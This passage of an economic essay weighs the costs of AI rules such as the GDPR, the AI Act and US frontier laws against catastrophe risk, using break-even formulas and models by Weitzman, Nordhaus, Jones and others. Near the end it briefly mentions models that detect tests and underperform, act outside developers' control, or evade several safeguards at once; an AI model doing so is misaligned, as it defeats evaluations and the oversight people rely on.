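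The two questions cover different things, so the answers need not match. People also tend to ask more for giving up something they have than they would pay to get it. If Europeans have a right to privacy, the amount they would accept to give it up is the more relevant measure of what they would lose without it. If companies have a right to use the data, the relevant measure is what people would pay to stop them. Choosing between these measures is partly a moral decision, and it can make the estimated value of privacy several times higher or lower.

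Respondents were also not spending real money. About a quarter to a third said they already paid or would pay for services such as news, social media and generative AI, but no more than 10% had a subscription to any of them.

### Can there be too many new products?

Losing an app can leave people no worse off even when the law prevents no harm, a possibility not considered so far. In 1986 the economists Gregory Mankiw and Michael Whinston showed that this can happen when each product has a fixed cost, because companies that are free to enter a market may then launch too many products.

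A company counts all its revenue as a gain, including revenue it takes from competitors, so it may launch a product that wasn't worth developing from society's point of view. When a customer moves from one product to an equally good one, society gains nothing and still bears the cost of developing the second. A company also ignores any value that its customers get but don't pay for, so it may decide not to launch a product that would have been worth having.

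Suppose two apps each cost €100,000 to develop and earn exactly that much, so their developers only just break even:

| | Near-copy of existing apps | New kind of app |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | €100,000 | €100,000 |
| Revenue taken from other apps | −€70,000 | −€20,000 |
| Extra value to users beyond what the app earns | €20,000 | €60,000 |
| Development cost | −€100,000 | −€100,000 |
| Gain to society | −€50,000 | €40,000 |

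A law that deters both apps reduces the count by two but leaves society €10,000 better off, because it saves €50,000 on the first app and loses €40,000 on the second. Deterring an app that just breaks even benefits society only if the revenue the app would take from competitors exceeds the extra value it would give users.

If Google's store had too many apps before the GDPR, at least part of the fall in new ones would have been a benefit, even if it did nothing for privacy. Janßen and colleagues concluded that the store had too many only if the true consumer surplus was less than 28% of their estimate. That is a wide margin, but it depends on the same uncertain estimate of how users react to prices.

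### AI startups

Nobody appears to have made a similar calculation for AI startups. Many of them build products on the same few models, so some will resemble the near-copy in the table. If compliance costs deter 10 of 30 companies from selling software that summarises meetings, customers will hardly notice, and the engineers can work on something else. A count of startups or venture deals would still show a fall of a third.

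The argument is weaker when startups try different things. Nobody can reliably tell which of 30 new uses of AI in medicine will work, so a rule that deters 10 of them will probably prevent some successes. Other companies can also copy a successful idea, which benefits society in ways the startup doesn't profit from. To judge the loss, researchers need to know how different the deterred startups would have been from the remaining ones.

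Estimates of whether the AI Act's high-risk duties leave people worse off need to include people other than the customers. An employer may value a cheap tool for ranking applicants even though it wrongly rejects qualified people. An estimate of consumer surplus would include the employer's benefit, since the employer is the customer, but not the rejected applicants' loss. If the duties remove that tool from the market, the estimate would show a loss even if the applicants gain more than the employer loses.

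### Model launches

A delayed model differs from an app that never appears, because people eventually get it and can use another model in the meantime. Suppose a new model would be worth €100 a month to a user and the best available alternative is worth €95. A two-month delay would then cost that user €10. If no alternative can do the same work, the loss could be close to €200, the new model's full value over those two months. GovAI found that 11% of releases came late to the EU or never arrived, but it is hard to tell how much welfare Europeans lost without comparing each release with what they could use instead.

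A developer's lost sales are also a poor measure of the loss to society. In the earlier calculation, a one-month delay cost Anthropic $57 million. If most of the missing customers used a competitor's model that month, much of that money went to the competitor.

However, developers earn only part of what a model is worth. A programmer who pays $20 a month for a model that saves $500 worth of work gains $480 that the developer doesn't receive. Competitors also learn from each new model. If a model does something no other model can, the loss from delaying it could be many times the developer's lost profit. The first model of its kind is therefore likely to be worth more to society than its developer earns, though the tenth similar one may be worth less.

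The finding that nobody can predict success matters less for delayed models than for missing apps. Developers test a model before launch, and people in other countries are already using it, so researchers can find out what Europeans are missing. But they can't easily observe the harm that a delay or a safety rule prevents, especially if that harm is very large but too rare to show up in a few years of data.

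### Measuring value instead of counting products

Google could settle much of the dispute about the app study by publishing which apps it removed in 2018 and which developers withdrew. Janßen and colleagues could then repeat their estimates without the apps that Google removed or rejected.

Researchers could measure lost value directly when an AI product launches in some places later than others. Meta's AI agent Muse, for example, reached Britain before the EU. Researchers could offer a random sample of British users different amounts of real money to give up Muse for a month, while still letting them use other agents. If the average user wanted £4 and 10 million people in the EU would have used Muse, they would lose about £40 million in value for each month of delay. Researchers would also need to record unauthorised purchases and leaks of personal data among British users, use these to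 estimate the harm that the delay spared people in the EU, and subtract it from the loss.

Researchers should start testing hiring software before the high-risk duties apply in December 2027. They could run the same real job applications through the tools on the market and have recruiters check the results without knowing which tool produced them. Later, they could compare the tools that left the market with those that stayed. If the tools that left had wrongly rejected more qualified applicants, some of the fall in the number of products would be beneficial. If they were just as accurate and cheaper, employers would have lost useful products and applicants would have gained nothing.

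## Can average effects on innovation judge rules against catastrophe?

GDPR studies estimate average effects on profits, investment and new apps. These estimates can help predict what a frontier safety rule would cost, but not how far it would reduce the risk of a catastrophe. Hiring software handles thousands of applications, so recruiters can check how often it rejects qualified people. There is no such record for the harm that frontier safety rules address, such as a model helping someone to kill a million people, because it has never happened.

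### The break-even probability

A rule against catastrophe is worthwhile if:

Δp × L > C

Here Δp is how much the rule reduces the yearly probability of a catastrophe, L is the loss from a catastrophe, and C is the rule's yearly cost, including delayed and abandoned products. The break-even value of Δp, at which the expected benefit equals the cost, is C / L.

If a rule costs $10 billion a year and a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, C / L is 0.001. The rule breaks even if it cuts the annual probability of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, for example from 0.5% to 0.4%. American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they assess safety policies (Jones, 2025, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*). At that value, a $10 trillion loss is equivalent to a million deaths.

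| Yearly cost of the rule | Loss from a catastrophe | Break-even cut in annual probability |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $10 trillion | 0.1 percentage points |
| $100 billion | $10 trillion | 1 percentage point |
| $10 billion | $100 trillion | 0.01 percentage points |
| $30 million | $10 trillion | 0.0003 percentage points |
| $30 million | $1 billion | 3 percentage points |
| $10 billion | $1 billion | Impossible |

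The $30 million is the compliance cost given earlier for 15 frontier developers, and $1 billion is the property damage at which California's definition of catastrophic risk starts. So a cheap rule could pay for itself even if it had only a tiny effect on the largest disasters. But a $10 billion rule can't pay for itself by preventing a $1 billion accident, even one that would otherwise happen every year.

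A rule also can't remove more risk than there is. If the annual probability of a $10 trillion catastrophe is 0.05%, even a rule that eliminated the risk would not be worth $10 billion a year. If the probability is 1%, a rule has to remove a tenth of the risk to be worth that much.

Evidence from the GDPR can inform only C, the cost of a rule. Even a study showing that a rule costs almost nothing would not show that it prevents anything. Better cost studies would help, but often not enough to settle the question. In the study of missing apps, for example, the higher estimate of lost consumer surplus was less than twice the lower one. An error of that size in C would move the break-even probability from 0.1 to about 0.18 percentage points, whereas two people can easily disagree about the probability of an AI catastrophe by a factor of a hundred.

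### What eight years without a catastrophe can show

The oldest language models in GovAI's study of delays date from June 2018, a few weeks after the GDPR took effect. AI has caused no catastrophe on this scale in the eight years since. If a catastrophe has the same probability p every year, and each year is independent, the chance of eight years without one is (1 − p)^8.

Statisticians commonly reject a value of p if it would give the observed result less than a 5% chance. Setting the formula equal to 5% gives the highest value they would accept:

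p = 1 − 0.05^(1/8) ≈ 31%

Eight years without an event are therefore compatible, at 95% confidence, with an annual probability of up to about 31%. This is an upper limit, not an estimate, since the same record is compatible with a probability of zero. A longer record without an event would lower the limit slowly, to 9.5% after 30 years, 3% after 100 and 0.1% after about 3,000.

Such a record is even less useful for measuring a rule's effect. Suppose a rule halved the annual probability of catastrophe from 0.2% to 0.1%. The chance of eight quiet years would rise from 98.4% to 99.2%, a difference too small to detect. A difference-in-differences study would probably find no catastrophes in either country, and so estimate that the rule had no effect.

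The models have also changed. A language model from 2018 could hardly write a coherent page, so its record of doing no great harm is little evidence about models that can find weaknesses in computer systems. If only the last two years are relevant, the upper limit is 78%.

### Weitzman and Nordhaus on extreme losses

The break-even formula uses a single known loss, but a catastrophe could cost $1 trillion, $100 trillion or everything people have. Economists call a distribution of losses fat-tailed if the probability falls slowly as the losses get larger. Suppose a $100 billion loss has a 1% chance of happening each year, which adds $1 billion to the expected annual loss. If a loss ten times as large is only five times less likely, it adds $2 billion. The next step adds $4 billion, and if the pattern continues, the total grows without limit, so the largest and rarest events contribute most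 to it.

The economist Martin Weitzman argued that fat tails are hard to avoid when people have little experience of a danger. The argument in Weitzman (2009), *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, runs roughly as follows:

1. Suppose losses really follow a bell curve, in which extreme losses are vanishingly rare. Nobody knows how wide the curve is, so researchers have to estimate its width from past data.
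2. Past data contain few extreme events, so they can't rule out a much wider curve.
3. Averaging over all the possible widths gives a distribution with a fatter tail than a bell curve.
4. Each further loss hurts more as people come closer to losing everything. In the model, this harm grows faster than the probability shrinks, so the value of protection against the worst outcomes has no limit.

Weitzman called this result the "dismal theorem". He capped the loss by putting a value on the survival of civilisation, much as economists put a value on a life, so he did not conclude that people should spend everything they have on prevention. How much they should give up depends heavily on that value, which nobody knows how to choose. If it is 1,000 times a year's consumption per person, people should give up about 83% of their consumption to avoid a 0.5% chance of the end of civilisation. If it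 is 100 times, which is closer to the usual value of one life, the same formula gives 33%.

Weitzman, writing about climate change, listed "runaway computer systems" among other possible disasters. He thought climate change more worrying, but admitted that this might be little more than intuition. He asked how far data and scientific theory constrain estimates of the worst outcomes. Astronomers know enough about asteroids' orbits and past collisions to put the chance of a large impact very low. AI has a short record, and no established theory limits how much harm it could do, so in this respect it is more like climate change than asteroids.

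William Nordhaus, who pioneered the economics of climate change, accepted that extreme events can matter enormously but thought Weitzman's theorem needed very strong assumptions. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), he pointed out that Weitzman's model treats losing all consumption as infinitely bad. A society that believed this would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of a collision were one in 10 billion, or far smaller, whereas real societies accept tiny risks when removing them is extremely expensive.

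The expected loss can be finite even when the tail is fat. If a loss ten times as large is 100 times less likely, the tail is still fat, but each tenfold step adds only a tenth as much to the expected loss as the one before. The expected loss in the earlier example then levels off at about $1.1 billion. Nordhaus examined economic collapses in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007 and found that the tail was not fat enough for the dismal theorem to apply at normal levels of risk aversion. This is weak evidence about AI, because a country in collapse can still trade with the rest of the world, while an AI catastrophe might affect every country at once.

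His objection most relevant to regulation is that the theorem contains no policy. If nobody can stop the largest asteroids, their size makes no difference to what a government should do. In the break-even formula, if Δp is zero, the product of Δp and L is zero however large L is.

Weitzman had answered an earlier version of the critique in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009). He agreed that capping losses removes the infinity, but objected that the recommended policy then depends on where economists set the cap. He also doubted that governments could safely wait and correct course later, because about 35% of any extra carbon dioxide is still in the atmosphere after a century. With AI, waiting is riskiest for open-weight models, because developers can't recall them.

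Weitzman gives a good reason not to treat the unknown probability of an AI catastrophe as zero. But as Nordhaus's objection shows, his argument is no guide to which rules would reduce that probability.

### How much risk would faster growth justify?

*The A.I. Dilemma*, by the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023), compares AI's possible benefits with the risk of human extinction. In its simplest model, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of extinction for each year of use. People can stop using AI at any time and keep their gains. A year of life in the model is worth about six times what an average American consumes in a year.

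Using AI is worth the risk as long as the growth rate exceeds the annual risk multiplied by the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. At the start, growth is 10%, the annual risk is 1%, and a year of life is worth six times a year's consumption. The risk multiplied by the value of life is therefore 6%, which is less than the growth rate, so people should use AI. As they get richer, they value life more relative to consumption, and they should stop when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption.

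How soon they should stop depends on how quickly extra income loses its value to them. If every doubling of income improves life by the same amount, they should continue for 40 years, which would raise their consumption 55-fold but carry a one in three chance of extinction. If extra income loses its value faster, as many economists assume, they should stop after four and a half years, with consumption 57% higher and a total risk of 4%. If the annual risk is 2% instead of 1%, they should not start under either assumption, because 2% × 6 is 12%.

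Jones made up both risk figures for illustration. Experience so far can't show which is closer to the truth, since the chance of eight years without a catastrophe is 92% if the annual risk is 1% and 85% if it is 2%.

A second model assumes that adopting AI carries a one-time risk of extinction. In return, consumption grows by 10% a year instead of 2%, or immediately becomes infinite. The table shows the highest risk worth accepting. A higher risk aversion figure means extra income loses value faster.

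| Risk aversion | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

With risk aversion of 2 or 3, even infinite consumption justifies only a little more risk than 10% growth does, because people who are already rich gain little from consuming more. Medical progress justifies much more risk because it gives people extra years of life, the same thing extinction would take away. But the model assumes an extreme medical advance, a cut in the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, which would double life expectancy from 100 years to 200.

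These models leave out anything people might do to make AI safer. An online extension of the model, *An Extension for EAs and a Summary for Non-economists*, covers a pause before adoption. Its calculations, corrected in August 2025, show that a pause is the best choice in some cases.

Jones (2025) assumes that AI development goes ahead and calculates how much to spend on reducing the danger. The baseline is a 1% risk of extinction after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The calculation includes only people alive today, yet the optimal spending is still 15.8% of GDP every year for the ten years, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

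The recommended amount is so large because people place a high value on their lives. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than annual US GDP per person.

Since the true values are unknown, Jones repeated the calculation ten million times with values drawn at random from wide ranges, such as 0% to 2% for the risk. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations but zero in 33%, mainly those where the risk was tiny or the spending ineffective. In the baseline, the best level falls to zero if the spending is a fifth as effective.

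One percent of American GDP is roughly $290 billion a year, nearly 10,000 times the $30 million in the earlier table. If Jones is roughly right, compliance costs are a poor reason to reject an effective frontier rule. But Jones assumes that spending on safety reduces the risk, and does not test that assumption or whether a legal duty to publish a safety framework would have any effect.

### Adopting a risky technology gradually

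Jones models the risk for society as a whole. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, ask how quickly different sectors should adopt a technology that might prove disastrous. Waiting is useful because people learn about the danger over time and some sectors can't go back to the old technology after a disaster.

In the paper's main example, the old technology improves by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%. The new technology has a 20% chance of causing a disaster, which would arrive after 20 years on average. The disaster would cost each sector still using the technology one to five times its output, and half of the sectors that adopted it could not switch back. With these numbers, the safest sectors should adopt first, and the whole economy should take about 40 years to follow.

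If the new technology improves faster, by 3.8% a year, full adoption should take almost 60 years. Adoption is slower because the model assumes that a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong. When the future is very prosperous, a disaster would also destroy more, while a short delay loses little by comparison. Sectors where the damage would be smaller than the technology's output should instead adopt sooner when it improves faster.

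In this model, years without a disaster provide some reassurance, but slowly. Under the economists' rule for updating beliefs, the 20% probability falls to about 14% after eight such years and to about 8% after 20.

In the model, companies adopt the technology too early if they bear only part of the damage. Separate taxes for each sector could correct this. Where that is impractical, a government could restrict the technology in the most dangerous sectors until people know more. Acemoglu and Lensman see the AI Act's high-risk category as an example of this approach. Their model is less informative about frontier safety rules, which apply to developers and don't decide which industries may use AI.

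Two of their assumptions are especially important for policy. They assume that people learn about the danger equally fast however many sectors use the technology. If people learn mainly by using it, slow adoption also slows learning, and small trials may be better than waiting. They also leave out ways of preventing misuse, but acknowledge that faster adoption could be best if regulation or something else prevented misuse. An effective frontier safety rule could therefore be a reason to adopt AI faster. The economists urge caution about their conclusions because the numbers in the model are very uncertain.

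### Can tail risk justify any rule?

Weitzman asked whether a principle like his would "freeze all progress" if people took it too literally, and said he did not have the full answer. Opponents of AI regulation have good reason to raise this objection. If a catastrophe would cost $1,000 trillion, a $10 billion rule needs to cut the annual probability by only 0.001 percentage points to justify its cost. Supporters of almost any rule could claim a reduction that small, and nobody could disprove it.

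The same reasoning can support the opposite policy. AI might help to stop a pandemic that would otherwise kill a billion people, so a rule that slows AI might cause a catastrophe. Unless there is evidence that one of these tiny probabilities is larger than the other, the size of the possible loss doesn't help us choose between the policies.

Supporters of a rule should therefore explain step by step how it would reduce the probability. Suppose the annual probability of a $10 trillion catastrophe is 0.5%, and 80% of the danger comes from developers the rule covers. In 20% of cases, the rule reveals a danger that they would otherwise have missed, and in half of those, someone acts in time to prevent the harm:

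Δp = 0.5% × 80% × 20% × 50% = 0.04 percentage points

This is worth $4 billion a year, far more than a $30 million rule costs but less than a $10 billion one. If nobody reads the reports that a rule requires, the last number is zero and so is the benefit. This is a serious possibility for California's SB 53, which relies mainly on developers' own published plans.

Shulman and Thornley partly answer the worry about unlimited demands in *Longtermism's Limited Role*. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already implies much more spending on preventing catastrophes, even without counting all the people who might live in the distant future. They reject counting those people as a guide for democracies because it would demand extreme sacrifices from people today. Leaving them out limits L, but supporters of a rule must still show that it reduces the probability of catastrophe.

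In a model by the economist Joshua Gans, holding companies liable for the harm they cause works better in many scenarios than restricting them beforehand. Liability itself lowers the probability of catastrophe, so in the formula a frontier rule should get credit only for any further reduction. But a company worth $1 trillion can't pay for a $10 trillion catastrophe, so it has too little reason to prevent one, and nobody could collect damages after human extinction.

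### The lives that delay could cost

If AI speeds up medical research, delaying AI could lead to more deaths. This loss belongs in C, and it could be far larger than any compliance cost. One version of Jones's model assumes that AI would cut the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year. In a country of 340 million people, roughly the population of the United States, that would save 1.7 million lives a year. A one-month delay would then lead to about 142,000 more deaths, a loss of $1.4 trillion if each life is valued at $10 million. To justify that delay, a rule would have to reduce the total probability of a $10 trillion catastrophe by 14 percentage points.

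An AI powerful enough to halve the death rate might also be able to do more than $10 trillion in damage. If the catastrophe killed all 340 million people, the loss at the same value per life would be $3,400 trillion, and the rule would need to reduce the total probability by only about 0.04 percentage points. An estimate that assumes a very powerful AI when counting benefits and a much weaker one when counting dangers will be biased against safety rules, and an estimate that does the reverse will be biased in their favour.

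A month's delay to one model would probably cause far fewer deaths than this, because medical researchers could use other models in the meantime. The objection is much weaker against the current American frontier laws than against a long pause in all frontier development, which would leave researchers without a better alternative.

### Could a rule make AI more dangerous?

A strict rule may move AI development to companies or countries that take less care. This reduces Δp and can make it negative. Suppose there would be a 1% annual risk of catastrophe if careful developers did all frontier work, and a rule cuts this to 0.9%. Less careful developers outside the rule would pose a 2% risk if they did all of it. If a share s of the work moves to them, the total risk is roughly:

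(1 − s) × 0.9% + s × 2%

The total rises above the original 1% once more than about 9% of the work has moved. The rule could then have made the world more dangerous, even if it looks successful when regulators check the companies it covers.

Current American frontier laws are unlikely to drive that much work elsewhere, because compliance appears to cost large developers well under 1% of revenue. Licensing or a ban on large training runs would give developers a stronger reason to move. A rule could also improve safety elsewhere if it makes companies publish safety methods that developers there copy.

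### Evidence about the probability

Researchers can't measure Δp directly, but they can look for evidence on the steps that lead to a catastrophe, such as reports of smaller incidents. Suppose developers report 40 cases a year in which a model acts outside their control. If each had a one in 100,000 chance of becoming a catastrophe, the annual risk from such cases would be about 0.04%. If the chance were one in 1,000, it would be about 4%. Incident reports can provide the number of cases, but people still have to judge how close each one came to catastrophe. Reports may also increase only because developers have become better at noticing incidents.

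Tests of dangerous capabilities can help with that judgement. If a model can't help a novice make a dangerous virus even after its developer removes its safeguards, one route to catastrophe is probably closed for now. But a low score may instead reflect a weak test, or a model that detected the test and performed below its ability. If the model can help, researchers still need to know how many people would try and what else would stop them.

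Experts can directly estimate the probability of catastrophe, but there is little evidence that they are good at this kind of forecast. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. A 5% risk is about 0.1% a year if spread evenly over 50 years, but about 0.5% a year if spread over ten. Researchers should therefore specify a period in their surveys. They should also ask for the probability with and without a particular rule, since the difference is Δp. They can check forecasters' accuracy on events that happen sooner, such as when a model will first pass a given safety test.

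Safety records are more informative in aviation than in nuclear power. Airlines operate so many flights that investigators can learn from near misses and see whether a change reduces them. Severe nuclear accidents are much rarer, so engineers estimate their probability by combining the probabilities of the failures that would have to happen together. If a cooling system fails once in 100 years, its backup fails one time in 100 and operators fail to fix the problem one time in ten, the annual probability of an accident is one in 100,000. But this calculation assumes that the failures are independent. At Fukushima in 2011, a tsunami disabled main and backup systems together. An AI agent that tried to get around its safeguards could also defeat several of them at once, so multiplying their separate failure rates could greatly understate the risk.

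Some of this evidence will exist only if governments require it. *Radical Optionality* argues that governments should build the capacity to govern advanced AI now, because they risk acting too early with poor information or too late to have much effect. A reporting duty can add to that capacity even before it prevents any harm. If the reports show that the danger is small, they can also save the cost of a stricter rule.

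To test whether a rule works, regulators should record each time a developer fixed, delayed or withheld a model because of it, and ask independent experts what would probably have happened otherwise. A few convincing cases could be enough to justify a rule that costs $30 million a year. To justify one that costs $10 billion a year, supporters would need evidence that the danger is substantial and that the rule removes a large part of it.
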